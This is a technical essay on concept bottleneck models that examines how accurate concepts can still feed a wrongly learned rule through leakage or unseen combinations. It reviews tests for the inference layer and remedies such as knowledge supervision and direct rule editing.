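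An extractor trained on thousands of photos can also average out individual workers' mistakes, which could make its predictions more reliable than the labels. It can also pick up differences of degree, such as the length of a beak, that a yes-or-no label omits. Both would be legitimate ways to exceed 37.5%, so Saralajew and colleagues treat the figure as the centre of a rough reference range, not an upper limit.

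They tested the alternative explanation, that models use evidence from elsewhere in the image, by restricting how much of the photo could influence each feature. They trained the extractors on concepts alone, using per-species labels.

| Area visible to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from soft values |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
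| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to patches of 33 × 33 pixels lowered concept accuracy by about five points but species accuracy by 29 points. Much of the information about species therefore seems to come from outside the small region where a person would look for a given attribute. Some of the loss may be legitimate, because a small patch can't show a wing's overall shape, and changing the network may have had other effects. When the researchers trained the 33-pixel model jointly on species labels, its species accuracy rose to 55.0% while its concept accuracy fell to 70.6%.

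Small patches don't ensure that a model uses the right part of the bird either. In the 33-pixel model trained on per-species labels, the strongest response was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour or pattern of other parts, which works because the head is a good guide to the species. With per-photo labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

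The concept embedding model's concept values hardly depended on the relevant part. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept described, the concept value fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

This also affects the rule. If the value for "curved beak" tracks the species, the inference layer learns to treat it as evidence about the species. If someone then looks at the beak and corrects the value, the new value means something different from what the layer learned. The audit didn't test such corrections, and it covers only one dataset, though that dataset is the standard benchmark for these models.

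### What hard concept values fix

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the inference layer receives it. In the two-bit example, this would remove the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, and the linear layer's training accuracy could no longer exceed 75%. Lockhart and colleagues tested rounding on data where the concepts gave no information about the label. Models with soft values still scored well, while models with rounded values dropped to about 50%, as they should. Parisini and colleagues also found leakage scores close to zero for models with hard concepts.

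Rounding limits how much information each concept can carry, but many rounded concepts together can still carry a lot. Mahinpei and colleagues generated 100 meaningless yes-or-no concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random. The true values of these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, compared with 92% for an extractor's soft values. In the audited bird models, the rounded concepts still identified more than two thirds of the birds.

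Rounding can also make a model much less accurate when its list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) therefore argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth keeping. He trained a bird model with 22 named concepts and 500 extra units without concept labels. An additional loss term penalised wrong species predictions when the 22 predicted concepts were replaced with their true values. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for an independently trained model with only the 22 concepts, and it still responded well to interventions.

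On average, 4.3 of the model's five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without extra units, compared with only 2.0 without the additional loss term. Leakage therefore doesn't have to distort how an inference layer weighs the named concepts. But this comparison is between two learned rules, and no one has checked either against an intended rule. The extra 26 points of accuracy also come from unnamed units.

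Hard values don't solve the problem of combinations missing from the training data. In the two-bit task with a missing row, the values were exactly 0 or 1, and the linear layer still learned a wrong rule. A model can also leak even when its training data cover every combination, as may have happened with the digit-addition model that had concept labels for 20% of pairs.

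## How to test the inference layer

The most direct test of a learned rule is to score it on true concept values, as in the parity experiment, without using the images or the extractor.

### Scoring the rule on true concept values

To compute rule F1, Bortolotti and colleagues first match the model's concepts to the annotated ones. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find the pairing that gives the strongest correlation between predictions and annotations on the test data. They then translate the annotations into the model's codes, feed these to the inference layer and score the labels it predicts.

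Models trained without concept labels need this matching step, which becomes unreliable when a model uses one code for several digits. Full concept supervision fixes what each code means, so researchers can skip the matching and feed the annotations directly into the inference layer.

With two digits, the researchers could score all 100 pairs. For the Clevr scenes, which have more than 85 million combinations, they scored a random sample of 100, and for the driving scenes a sample of 2,000. If a layer labels all $n$ randomly chosen combinations correctly, its error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. At that bound, a layer with a perfect score on the sample could still be wrong on about 2.5 million Clevr combinations or 3,100 driving combinations. Random samples are good at finding widespread errors but can easily miss rare ones, so designers who care about a particular case, such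 as a pedestrian at a green light, should test it directly.

The test requires a correct answer for every combination it uses. If nobody has written the rule down, as with the bird photographs, experts would have to label a sample of combinations.

The test also covers only definite concept values, so when a layer relies on leakage, a low score doesn't show how often the whole model will be wrong in use.

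### Why seen and unseen combinations need separate scores

Suppose a truth table for the parity task gets all 75 digit pairs seen in training right and all 25 unseen pairs wrong. Its accuracy over the 100 pairs is 75%, the same as that of a table with 25 errors on seen pairs and none on unseen pairs. Scoring seen and unseen pairs separately shows the difference. The first table gets 100% on seen pairs and 0% on unseen pairs, so it needs information that the training data lack. The second gets 67% and 100%, so it has not fitted its training data.

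A single score also depends heavily on where the test combinations come from. The model has already seen nearly all the concept combinations annotated in ordinary test images. If combinations are drawn uniformly from the 21 driving concepts, more than 99% are unseen and many are impossible. The same layer could score almost perfectly on the first set and no better than chance on the second.

### Holding out whole combinations

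Testing the complete model on unfamiliar combinations requires images of them. Researchers can remove every image of certain combinations from the training set and test on those images, as in the biased parity experiment. Each concept value must still appear in training in other combinations, or the extractor may fail simply because it wasn't trained on that value.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks in which concepts and labels follow known rules. Most tasks come with a generator, so researchers can specify in a configuration file which combinations to use for training and which for testing. The real driving scenes have no generator.

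Low label accuracy on held-out images can come from either the concept extractor or the inference layer, so researchers should also feed the inference layer the true concept values for the same combinations. If it labels them correctly, the errors come from the extractor's concept values.

Holding out combinations tests only how a training method handles a gap that the researchers created. The deployed model will usually train on all the available images, so its gaps will be the combinations that nobody photographed. Researchers can't test those with images, but they can still feed them to the inference layer as concept values.

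### Correcting concepts and changing them

Interventions show how the label responds to a concept, but the usual kind does not fully test the rule. It corrects concepts to their true values, so it misses the errors caused by concept combinations absent from the training data.

In the car example, pedestrians and red lights always appear together in both the training and test footage. The car should stop for either, but it has learned a weight of 0 for pedestrians and 2 for red lights, with a bias of −1. The table shows what happens with one test image that contains a pedestrian and a red light.

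| What the layer receives | Pedestrian | Red light | Score | Output | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, with the red light missed | 1 | 0 | −1 | Go | Stop |
| Both concepts corrected | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stop | Stop |
| Red light then set to 0 on purpose | 1 | 0 | −1 | Go | Stop |

Correcting the red light makes the car stop, so an evaluator would record a successful intervention and attribute the original error to the extractor. But the extractor had detected the pedestrian, which would have been enough to stop the car under the intended rule.

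When a person corrects every concept on an ordinary test image, the layer receives that image's true combination, which belongs to the support $S$ (apart from rare combinations missing from the training sample). Full correction therefore gives 100% accuracy for the intended rule and for any wrong rule that fits the training data perfectly. Correcting only some of the concepts can give the layer an unfamiliar combination, but average accuracy after each correction doesn't show which errors came from the rule.

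The last row of the table is a counterfactual intervention. The evaluator gives a concept a value that it doesn't have in the image and compares the output with the intended rule's answer for the new combination. This exposes the error and scales better than testing every combination. Flipping each of the 21 driving concepts in fewer than 16,000 training frames takes at most 336,000 tests, compared with 2,097,152 for the full set. However, single flips miss errors that appear only when two or more concepts change together, and they sometimes produce combinations that no real scene could have.

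Skirzyński and colleagues also describe interventions that edit the image, for example by darkening the dots on a skin lesion until the extractor detects them. These test the extractor and the inference layer together, so a wrong label could again come from either one.

### Robots with a known rule

The robot benchmark that Skirzyński and colleagues built has a known labelling rule, which makes it possible to work out how well any inference layer could do. Each robot is a "Glorp" or a "Drent", depending on the score

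$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,(\text{pointy feet}) - 3\,(\text{knees}) - 2\,(\text{elbows}) - 16.5.$$

Each feature counts as 1 if the robot has it and 0 if not. The probability of "Glorp" is the sigmoid of $4.2s$, so for most robots the label is practically certain. Elbows affect the label but are not among the model's concepts.

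With the other seven concepts, the bottleneck model classified 84.5% of test robots correctly before interventions and 92.0% when given the true value of every concept. If all combinations of body parts are equally common, no model that ignores elbows can exceed about 93%, so the learned rule was close to the best the concept list allowed.

The researchers also tried a less suitable list of concepts, which replaced the single concept for pointy feet with one for each type of foot in the training data. The training robots had only six of the ten types. For a robot with an unfamiliar foot, all six concepts are correctly "absent", so the layer gets no information about whether the foot is pointy. With every concept corrected, the model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet but only 77% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 88% for an ordinary neural network working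 from the images alone.

Judging by the formula, the drop to 77% comes almost entirely from the missing concept, the shape of the foot, rather than from a badly learned rule. Without that concept, even the best possible rule would be right on only about 77% of robots, so a better inference layer with the same concepts could not recover the loss. Nobody could have made this calculation on a real dataset.

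In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made the rule wrong by requiring the weight on knees to be zero or higher, although its true value is negative. Training set the weight to zero, and accuracy on the training data fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On test images, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, because the extractor detected knees no better than chance and the zero weight removed the effect of those predictions. The fault appeared only when the researchers corrected the concepts, which raised accuracy by one or two points for the constrained model and about eight for the unconstrained model. Ordinary corrections were enough to reveal the fault because the training data includes robots with and without knees, so the error lies inside the support of that data.

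A test of the rule should also use true concept values for the corrections, because the source of the corrections affects the result. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. The bottleneck model improved 42% as much with the expert's answers as with true values, but only 11% as much with the language model's, mainly because the language model's answers about knees were guesses.

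A fall in accuracy after interventions may not mean that the rule is wrong, because an intervention also removes any leaked information. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by replacing predicted values with the model's own yes-or-no answers, which removes the leaked information without changing any concept. In bottleneck models with automatically generated concepts, this lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points on the robots concerned. Replacing the predicted values with the true ones lowered it by 5 to 15 points, so most of the fall came from losing the leaked information.

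The Sudoku benchmark uses a stricter rule: a single broken constraint makes a board invalid. Models could decline to label boards they were unsure about. In three of the four designs tested, between 38% and 49% of these boards remained undecided even after a person had verified all 27 concepts. The inference layers were still uncertain about boards with only a few broken constraints, although the intended rule makes those boards invalid.

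### Reading the weights or the formula

If the inference layer is a table of weights, a truth table or a formula, researchers can inspect it without choosing test cases. Bortolotti and colleagues published several learned tables in full, and an error in adding two digits is easy to find in a 10-by-10 grid.

For a linear layer, simple arithmetic can replace a very long search. Suppose designers want to know whether a car will stop for a pedestrian whatever else is in view. The lowest score it can give to any scene with a pedestrian comes from switching on every other concept with a negative weight, so the car always stops if

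$$w_{\text{pedestrian}} + b + \sum_{j \neq \text{pedestrian}} \min(w_j, 0) \;>\; 0.$$

With 21 concepts, this one sum covers 1,048,576 combinations. The car with weights of 0 and 2 and a bias of −1 fails because its sum is −1. With weights of 2 and 2, the sum is 1 and the car passes. The check can raise false alarms because the lowest score may belong to a scene that cannot occur.

Weights describe what the layer computes on definite values, but they are a poor guide to which concepts matter for the task when the concepts are correlated. In the driving example, weights of −1 and 3 fit the training footage as well as 1 and 1, although the first pair appears to make pedestrians a reason to keep driving. Nearly perfect correlation causes a similar problem. In ordinary linear regression, a correlation of 0.99 between two concepts makes the variance of each estimated weight about 50 times as large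 as with uncorrelated concepts.

If the layer is trained several times on different samples of the data and its weights vary widely while label accuracy stays the same, the data don't determine the weights. Stable weights are less informative, because a penalty on squared weights will split the weight evenly between strongly correlated concepts every time, whether or not the intended rule does.

Weights also mislead when concept values don't mean what their names suggest, as in the audited bird models.

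### Counting shortcuts before training

The rsbench collection includes countrss, a program that can count the reasoning shortcuts a task permits before anyone trains a model. Its inputs are the task's rule and the concept combinations in the training data. It represents each possible concept map as a grid of 0s and 1s that shows which true value becomes which predicted value. It then writes a logical formula whose solutions are the concept maps that give the correct label for every training example. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that the program estimates the number of solutions with an approximate counter because exact counting is usually too slow. The program also assumes that the extractor handles each concept separately, since the formula would otherwise become far too large.

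A high count of shortcuts suggests that labels alone won't teach the right concepts. A count of zero doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the right rule, because the program treats the rule as fixed. Suppose the label for two bits, $c_1$ and $c_2$, is $2c_1 + c_2$, and the training data contain every combination except (0, 1). Each label identifies its combination, so there are no shortcuts when the rule is fixed. But a model that learns the rule can assign any of the four labels to the missing combination, and three of those are wrong.

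The method of Takemura and colleagues is also limited to concept maps under explicit constraints. It checks whether any shortcut exists and, if so, proposes extra constraints that remove it. The counting method extends to learned rules, as the joint shortcut counts for the parity task show. For models with full concept supervision, designers only need to list the missing combinations and use $L^m - 1$.

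### Swapping extractors and inference layers

If two models use the same concepts, the extractor of one should work with the inference layer of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) tested this in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They trained five models independently on the bird photographs, with a concept-loss weight of 1, and tried all 20 pairings of one model's extractor with another's inference layer. Average species accuracy fell only 0.49 points, from 70.7% for the original models to 70.2% for the swapped pairs.

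They also ran the test on drawings of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes, and varied the weight on the concept loss.

| Concept-loss weight | Accuracy of original models | Accuracy after swapping | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

With weak supervision, each extractor developed a code that only its own inference layer could use. Swapping detects this without concept labels, so it is useful when annotations are scarce. But concept accuracy in these runs had fallen almost to chance, so anyone with annotations would have noticed the problem. A harder test of swapping would use a pair of leaky models with near-perfect concept accuracy, such as those Parisini and colleagues trained.

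Swapping can't detect a wrong rule that the models share. In the two-bit task with a missing row, every linear layer that fits the training data gets the fourth combination wrong. Five such models with accurate extractors would be interchangeable even though all five would make the same mistake.

In their bird experiments, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also fed the annotated concepts to the inference layers, which then identified 99.5% of the birds. A score that high suggests that they used the per-species annotations, since the best classifier in the audit reached only 37.5% with per-photo ones. If so, there are at most 200 combinations of true concepts, and the 99.5% measures the rule only on combinations that occur in training.

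In a further test, shuffling the order of the concepts before feeding them to the layers reduced accuracy to about 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. This rules out a layer that merely counts how many concepts are present, but not one that uses the right concepts in the wrong way.

Researchers could make the comparison more relevant to the rule by feeding unseen combinations of concepts to all five layers and counting how often they disagree. Disagreement would show that the training data don't determine the labels for those combinations, and researchers could detect it without knowing the correct labels. Even if the layers agreed, they could all be wrong.

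### What to report beside concept accuracy

A study that wants to support claims about a model's rule should report:

- how many of the plausible concept combinations are missing from the training data, or an estimate if there are too many to list;
- the accuracy of the inference layer on true concept values, separately for seen and unseen combinations, with more than one correct label among the unseen ones;
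- label accuracy on images of held-out combinations;
- the results of counterfactual interventions on the concepts that matter most, judged against the intended rule;
- the change in label accuracy when the model's own yes-or-no answers replace its soft values, and when the true values do;
- how much the learned rules differ between training runs, especially on unseen combinations.

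## Ways to make the model learn the intended rule

If these tests show that the learned rule is wrong, or that the training data do not determine the rule, designers have to supply the missing information. Some methods constrain the learned rule β, some constrain the concept map α, and some constrain only the combination of the two. Methods that constrain only α do not help if the model's concepts are already accurate.

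The guarantees for a fixed rule, limits on which concepts affect which labels, and direct edits hold regardless of how well training goes. The other guarantees in the table hold only when training reaches the lowest possible loss, which it often doesn't in practice.

| Method | Constrains | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge supervision | β | The right label for every supervised combination | A correct answer for each combination |
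| Rule fixed in advance | β | The intended rule everywhere | Writing the complete rule |
| Several tasks with shared concepts | Both, but mainly α | Different codes for combinations with different sets of labels | Labels for more tasks |
| Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive penalties | α | At best, a different code for each combination | Extra training |
| Images of missing combinations | Both together | The right label for each added combination | Finding or making the images |
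| Limits on which concepts affect which labels | β, and sometimes α | No direct effect from excluded concepts | Knowing which concepts are relevant |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | β | None | Little |
| Training on sparse concept changes | α and a linear β | Recovery of the concepts, up to order and scale | Assumptions that are hard to check |
| Feedback on explanations | β | None | A person who can recognise a wrong reason |
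| Editing the rule | β | The right answer wherever the edit is right | A rule short enough to read |

### Knowledge supervision

Knowledge supervision trains the inference layer without using images. Designers choose a set $K$ of concept combinations, feed each one to the layer as definite values, and penalise wrong labels. Bortolotti and colleagues do this by adding a term to the training loss:

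$$\mu \sum_{c \in K} -\log f_{\beta^*(c)}(c)$$

Here $f_y(c)$ is the probability the layer assigns to label $y$, and $\mu$ is the term's weight. The term reaches its minimum only when $\beta(c) = \beta^*(c)$ for every $c$ in $K$. If $K$ contains every combination, only the intended rule reaches this minimum.

The term adds little if $K$ contains only combinations already in the training data. With correct concepts, the label loss already requires $\beta = \beta^*$ on those combinations, so the term does not change which rules minimise the loss. In the biased parity task, designers could supervise all 75 digit pairs in the training data and still leave $2^{25}$ truth tables that fit. Each label for a missing pair halves that number, so labelling all 25 missing pairs leaves only the intended table.

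Supervising familiar combinations can still help a model that has not reached the optimum or that relies on soft concept values. In the parity experiment with full concept labels, knowledge supervision raised rule F1 on familiar pairs from 0.88 to 0.95. It also raised rule F1 on held-out pairs from 0.31 to 0.69, probably because the supervision included those pairs.

For familiar combinations, this supervision needs no extra data, because a dataset with concept annotations and labels already contains the necessary pairs. Independent training fits the inference layer to these pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest also collecting pairs from users' corrections, but a fully corrected image usually has a familiar combination too. For missing combinations, someone has to provide the labels. If designers can write the rule as a formula, a program can generate all the labels, but then they could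 also build the formula into the model. Knowledge supervision is therefore most useful when experts can judge individual cases but can't state the whole rule.

### Fixing the rule in advance

If the designers write the rule into the model, training changes only the concept extractor. The rule is then correct even for combinations of concepts that never occurred in training, provided the designers wrote it correctly and the concepts determine the label.

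Without concept labels, the extractor can still learn the wrong concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues gave DeepProbLog the correct rule, and its label F1 was 0.99 on both the parity task with all pairs and the Clevr scenes. But its concept F1 was only 0.43 on parity and 0.25 on Clevr.

On the biased parity task, a fixed rule guarantees correct labels for the missing pairs even if the concepts are wrong. To fit the training labels, the extractor must give all even digits codes of one parity and all odd digits codes of the other. The codes for an even digit followed by an odd one then always have an odd sum, even if the extractor reads every 4 as a 0. But a task that needed the digits themselves would expose the error.

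Full concept labels together with a fixed rule constrain both the mapping from inputs to concepts and the mapping from concepts to predictions. Giving the model prototypes, which are reference examples of each concept, requires less labeling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that prototypes helped several kinds of fixed-rule models avoid learning the wrong concepts.

### Several tasks that share concepts

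A second task can force the extractor to make distinctions that the first task doesn't need. Suppose a model has to learn two bits without concept labels, and all four combinations occur in training.

| First bit | Second bit | Label 1: exactly one bit is 1 | Label 2: the first bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With only the first label, the extractor can give (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same code. Adding the second label gives every combination its own pair of labels, so these two need different codes. If the designers fix both rules, the number of wrong concept maps that fit the data falls from 15 to zero.

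If the model learns its rules, the number of joint reasoning shortcuts falls from 160 to 16. The extractor can still use any of the 24 one-to-one codes for the four combinations, and only eight of these are harmless, because they just reorder the bits or rename their values. The other 16 mix the bits. For example, one of them has a unit for the first bit and another for whether the two bits differ. Processing each bit separately would rule out these mixed codes.

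Bortolotti and colleagues derive the general form of this constraint, but their published results don't include a model trained on several tasks. They also note that finding enough different tasks that use the same concepts can be hard.

A second task helps much less when the model's concepts are accurate. If no training image shows (0, 1), the model sees neither task's label for that combination, so the training data don't determine what the first rule should output for it.

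### Penalties on the concepts

Reconstruction, entropy and contrastive penalties also act on the extractor. A reconstruction penalty trains a second network to rebuild the image from the predicted concepts and some extra variables for style, such as handwriting. If 3 and 5 have the same code, that code doesn't specify which digit to draw. An entropy penalty pushes the extractor to use all its codes equally often, and contrastive learning also makes the extractor less likely to give different digits the same code.

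None of these penalties compares β with β*. An extractor that reads every digit correctly already gives each digit its own code, and it uses the codes equally often if the digits are equally common. The penalties therefore can't distinguish between the $2^{25}$ truth tables that fit the biased parity data.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the penalties separately and together on the parity task with all 100 pairs, but neither the concept scores nor the rule scores improved. Even with a penalty that keeps the digits apart, the model can still assign codes to the wrong digits.

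A concept penalty can improve the rule indirectly when poor concepts are the problem. In the digit-addition task without concept labels, the small entropy term improved both the concept and rule scores. That task has no joint shortcuts, so the term only had to help training reach the intended solution. The biased parity task, by contrast, has many wrong solutions that are equally good.

### Images of missing combinations

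If labelled images of a missing concept combination are added to the training data, the whole model must classify that combination correctly to reach the optimum. If the concepts are correct and the added images cover every missing combination, only the intended rule is optimal.

The effort required depends on the task. For the parity task, designers can place an existing image of a 4 next to an existing image of a 3. Rare traffic scenes are harder to collect. If a pedestrian at a green light appears in one of every 10,000 frames, finding 100 examples means searching about a million frames. Simulation or image editing may take less work, but the extractor could respond differently to artificial images.

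A hundred new images would make up less than 1% of a training set of 16,000 frames, so they might be too few to change the rule the model learns. Designers can repeat these images in the training set or increase their weight in the loss.

Knowledge supervision gives the inference layer the same information without images. The main advantage of images is that they also train the extractor on the new combination. This matters for an extractor that processes the whole photo, because it may have learned to infer one concept from another.

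### Limiting which concepts affect which labels

Designers may know which concepts are relevant to a label without knowing the full rule. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* turns this knowledge into a table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if concept $i$ may affect class $j$ and 0 otherwise. With a linear inference layer and no other inputs, the score for class $j$ is

$$s_j = b_j + \sum_i A_{ij}\,w_{ij}\,c_i.$$

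A zero in the table removes the corresponding weight, regardless of the training data. A similar table limits how the concepts influence one another inside the extractor.

These limits can greatly reduce the number of combinations the training data must cover. If only five of 20 yes-or-no concepts may affect a score, the data need to cover 32 combinations of those five instead of 1,048,576 of all 20. In the CLEVR-Hans scenes, where the large cube in the first class is always grey during training, such a table could prevent colour from counting towards that class. Colour could still count towards the third class, which requires a blue sphere and a yellow one. But the method can't help if a car's training data only show pedestrians and red lights together, because both concepts belong in the rule for stopping.

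One experiment used small pictures of clothing in ten classes, with eight concepts such as "tops" and "shoes". These concepts are too few to identify every class, and a linear classifier given their true values reached 60% accuracy. A standard concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, so about 31 points of its accuracy must have come from leakage.

Limiting only the links between concepts left accuracy at 90.3%, while limiting which concepts could affect which classes lowered it to 57.3%, so the measured leakage was zero. A permitted concept can still carry extra information, so even this second limit doesn't guarantee that nothing leaks. For example, T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all depend on "tops", and an extractor could in principle give them values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, which three linear scores can separate.

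With three more concepts, the limited model reached 92.3% accuracy, slightly above the standard model's 92.0%. On the bird photographs, it was less accurate than the standard model, at 71.1% compared with 73.8%. Training took between about 1 and 2.4 times as long, depending on the dataset, and peak memory did not increase.

The design also has an optional side channel, which passes information from the image to the label without naming it as a concept. Adding it raised accuracy on the incomplete clothing data to 92.4%. Training randomly switches the channel off to encourage the model to use its concepts, but predictions that depend on the channel don't follow a rule over named concepts.

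These experiments measured accuracy, leakage and the response to interventions, none of which shows whether the weights on the permitted concepts match an intended rule.

### When sparsity helps

A sparsity penalty favours rules that use few concepts. One common version penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Tapli and colleagues combine this with a penalty on squared weights to keep explanations short. A sparsity penalty can help the model learn the intended rule when that rule uses few concepts and the other concepts are only weakly related to the label.

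The penalty can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose again that pedestrians and red lights always appear together in a car's training footage, and that the score must be at least 1 for "stop" and at most −1 for "go". With a bias of −1, the two weights only have to add up to 2 to fit this footage. The intended rule, which is to stop for either one alone, requires each weight to be at least 2, for a total of 4. The penalty therefore favours weights of 2 and 0, which make the car ignore red lights, over the intended rule's weights of 2 and 2.

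A single misleading concept can also replace several relevant ones. If the car ahead brakes in every training scene that calls for stopping, and in no others, the model can fit the training data with a weight on "car ahead braking" alone. The resulting rule is simple and easy to read, but it fails when a pedestrian steps out and there is no car ahead.

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of sparsity to prove that a model can recover concepts without concept labels. The paper studies concepts inside language models. In its main example, a language model judges whether a person earns a six-figure salary, and its answer depends on occupation and, for middle-income occupations, on gender. These two concepts produce four classes of behaviour.

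The proof has two main assumptions. The first is that each class has a linear score, with the probability of class $k$ proportional to $\exp(w_k^\top z)$, where $z$ contains the concept values. This is enough to recover the concepts up to a linear mixture and a shift. The second is that every concept has some pair of classes where changing that concept alone can turn one class into the other, and changing any other single concept cannot. A loss term based on this assumption separates the mixed concepts, leaving only their order and scale undetermined.

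Goyal and colleagues tested the method on real biographies with simulated behaviour, using a disentanglement score that is 1 when each learned feature captures at most one concept. Across three language models, their method scored between 0.80 and 0.91, while training to predict the behaviour without the sparsity term scored at most 0.18.

Bortolotti and colleagues describe this as a variant of a concept bottleneck model that provably avoids joint shortcuts. But its assumptions exclude the parity and driving examples. A task with two labels has only one pair of classes, so the second assumption can hold for at most one concept. The two-bit rule also violates the first assumption, because it isn't linear. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their sparsity assumption is difficult to verify for a given dataset or model.

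### Correcting explanations

A person who sees that a model is using the wrong concept can correct its explanation. Stammer and colleagues turn such corrections into a training loss for the reasoning component:

$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\big(A_{id} - e_{id}\big)^2$$

$e_{id}$ is the estimated importance of attribute $d$ to the prediction for image $i$. $A_{id}$ is 1 if the attribute should count and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the feedback.

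They simulated the feedback with a user who knew the true class rules. The table shows accuracy on test images without the misleading features.

| Model and feedback | Classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, true rules | 3 | 81.71% | 91.31% |
| Concept-based, true rules | 7 | 90.97% | 94.96% |
| Concept-based, "never use grey" | 3 | 81.71% | 83.26% |
| Ordinary classifier, relevant objects marked | 7 | 84.50% | 89.26% |

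Feedback based on the true rules worked well, but real users may not know those rules in full. Telling the model never to use grey requires much less knowledge. This raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 52.98% to 83.50%, but overall accuracy rose by less than two percentage points. Average accuracy on the other two classes must therefore have fallen from about 96% to 83%, which the paper doesn't discuss.

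The instruction may also leave part of the original error in place. Every object has one of eight colours, so an object that has none of the seven non-grey colours must be grey. A model could stop using the grey attribute but still treat the other colours as evidence against the class. Feedback that excluded colour altogether for that class would prevent this.

Correcting explanations doesn't guarantee the intended rule. The loss changes how important each attribute appears to be on the training images, but it doesn't specify the label for a combination of attributes missing from those images. Explanations were also harder to correct for some rules than for others. In the seven-class version, the error in the explanations fell by 54% overall but by only 29% for the two classes that required counting objects. Stammer and colleagues suspect that their reasoning component was poor at counting.

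### Editing the rule directly

If the inference layer is simple enough to read, designers can correct it without retraining. In the biased parity model, they could change the 25 untrained entries in the truth table to "odd". In the car's model, which has a weight of 0 for pedestrians and 2 for red lights, they could raise the pedestrian weight to 2.

Designers should repeat their checks after changing a weight, because the change affects every scene that contains the concept, whereas an edit to a truth table affects only one combination. They should also test the complete model on images, because an extractor trained jointly with the old rule may produce soft values that work poorly with the new one.

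Truth tables quickly become too large to edit or even store as the number of concepts grows. Bortolotti and colleagues couldn't run two systems based on learned tables on the driving dataset, which has 21 concepts, because each system would have needed at least four arrays of $2^{21}$ entries.

In 2024, Debot and colleagues introduced concept-based memory reasoning, in which a model stores learned logical rules and a neural network selects one for each input. Designers can read the stored rules, but correcting a rule changes a prediction only when the network selects that rule. They would therefore have to test which rules the network selects as well as the rules themselves.

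## Whether a model with accurate concepts and a wrong rule is interpretable

Editing a rule helps only if someone notices that it is wrong. Supporters of concept bottleneck models expect people to notice because the models are interpretable, but "interpretable" can mean three different things. Legibility means that people can read the model's reasoning. Faithfulness means that the explanation matches what the model computes. Correctness means that the reasoning fits the domain, for example that a doctor would accept it as sound medicine.

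Legibility and faithfulness can both hold without correctness, as an invented case shows. A hospital trains a model to decide from chest x-rays which patients need an urgent scan. The model has two concepts, "lung nodule" and "swollen lymph nodes", and the doctors want a scan for anyone who has either. In the training data, every patient with swollen lymph nodes also has a nodule. The extractor makes no mistakes and outputs definite values. The inference layer computes

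$$s = 2\,(\text{nodule}) + 0\,(\text{swollen lymph nodes}) - 1$$

and recommends a scan when $s$ is positive.

| Patient has | In training? | Score | Model | Doctors' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Yes | −1 | No scan | No scan |
| Nodule only | Yes | 1 | Scan | Scan |
| Both | Yes | 1 | Scan | Scan |
| Swollen lymph nodes only | No | −1 | No scan | Scan |

A doctor can read this rule in a few seconds, so it is legible. For a patient with swollen lymph nodes alone, the explanation is that there is no nodule and that the lymph nodes did not affect the decision. This explanation is faithful because it describes exactly what the model computed. But the rule is medically wrong, and the patient goes home without a scan.

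A faithful explanation is also not necessarily legible, or vice versa. A printout of all 22,400 weights in the linear bird model would be faithful, but few people could follow it. Leakage leaves an explanation easy to read but incomplete. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A clinician who read that value as a grade would misunderstand the recommendation.

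Whether the chest model counts as interpretable depends on the definition, and Knab and colleagues note that the field has no commonly accepted one. Parisini and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can trace each output to the values of meaningful concepts, and the chest model meets this definition. Bortolotti and colleagues say that joint reasoning shortcuts harm interpretability because people can't easily match the learned concepts to the annotated ones, but in the chest model the concepts match perfectly. I doubt a better definition would settle much, because under any definition, a doctor who trusts this model's reasons will send home some patients who need a scan.

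### From accurate concepts to an interpretable model

The full argument from accurate concepts to an interpretable model has five claims, though people often treat it as a single step. Concept accuracy supports only the claim in the top row.

| Claim | What it needs beyond concept accuracy |
|---|---|
| The extractor predicts the annotated concepts | Clean annotations and representative test data |
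| Each concept value means what its name suggests | Evidence that the extractor uses the right part of the image and adds no other information |
| People can follow how the inference layer combines the values | A short list of concepts, a simple layer, and tests with real users |
| The explanation matches the computation | Definite concept values, or proof that the layer doesn't exploit soft ones |
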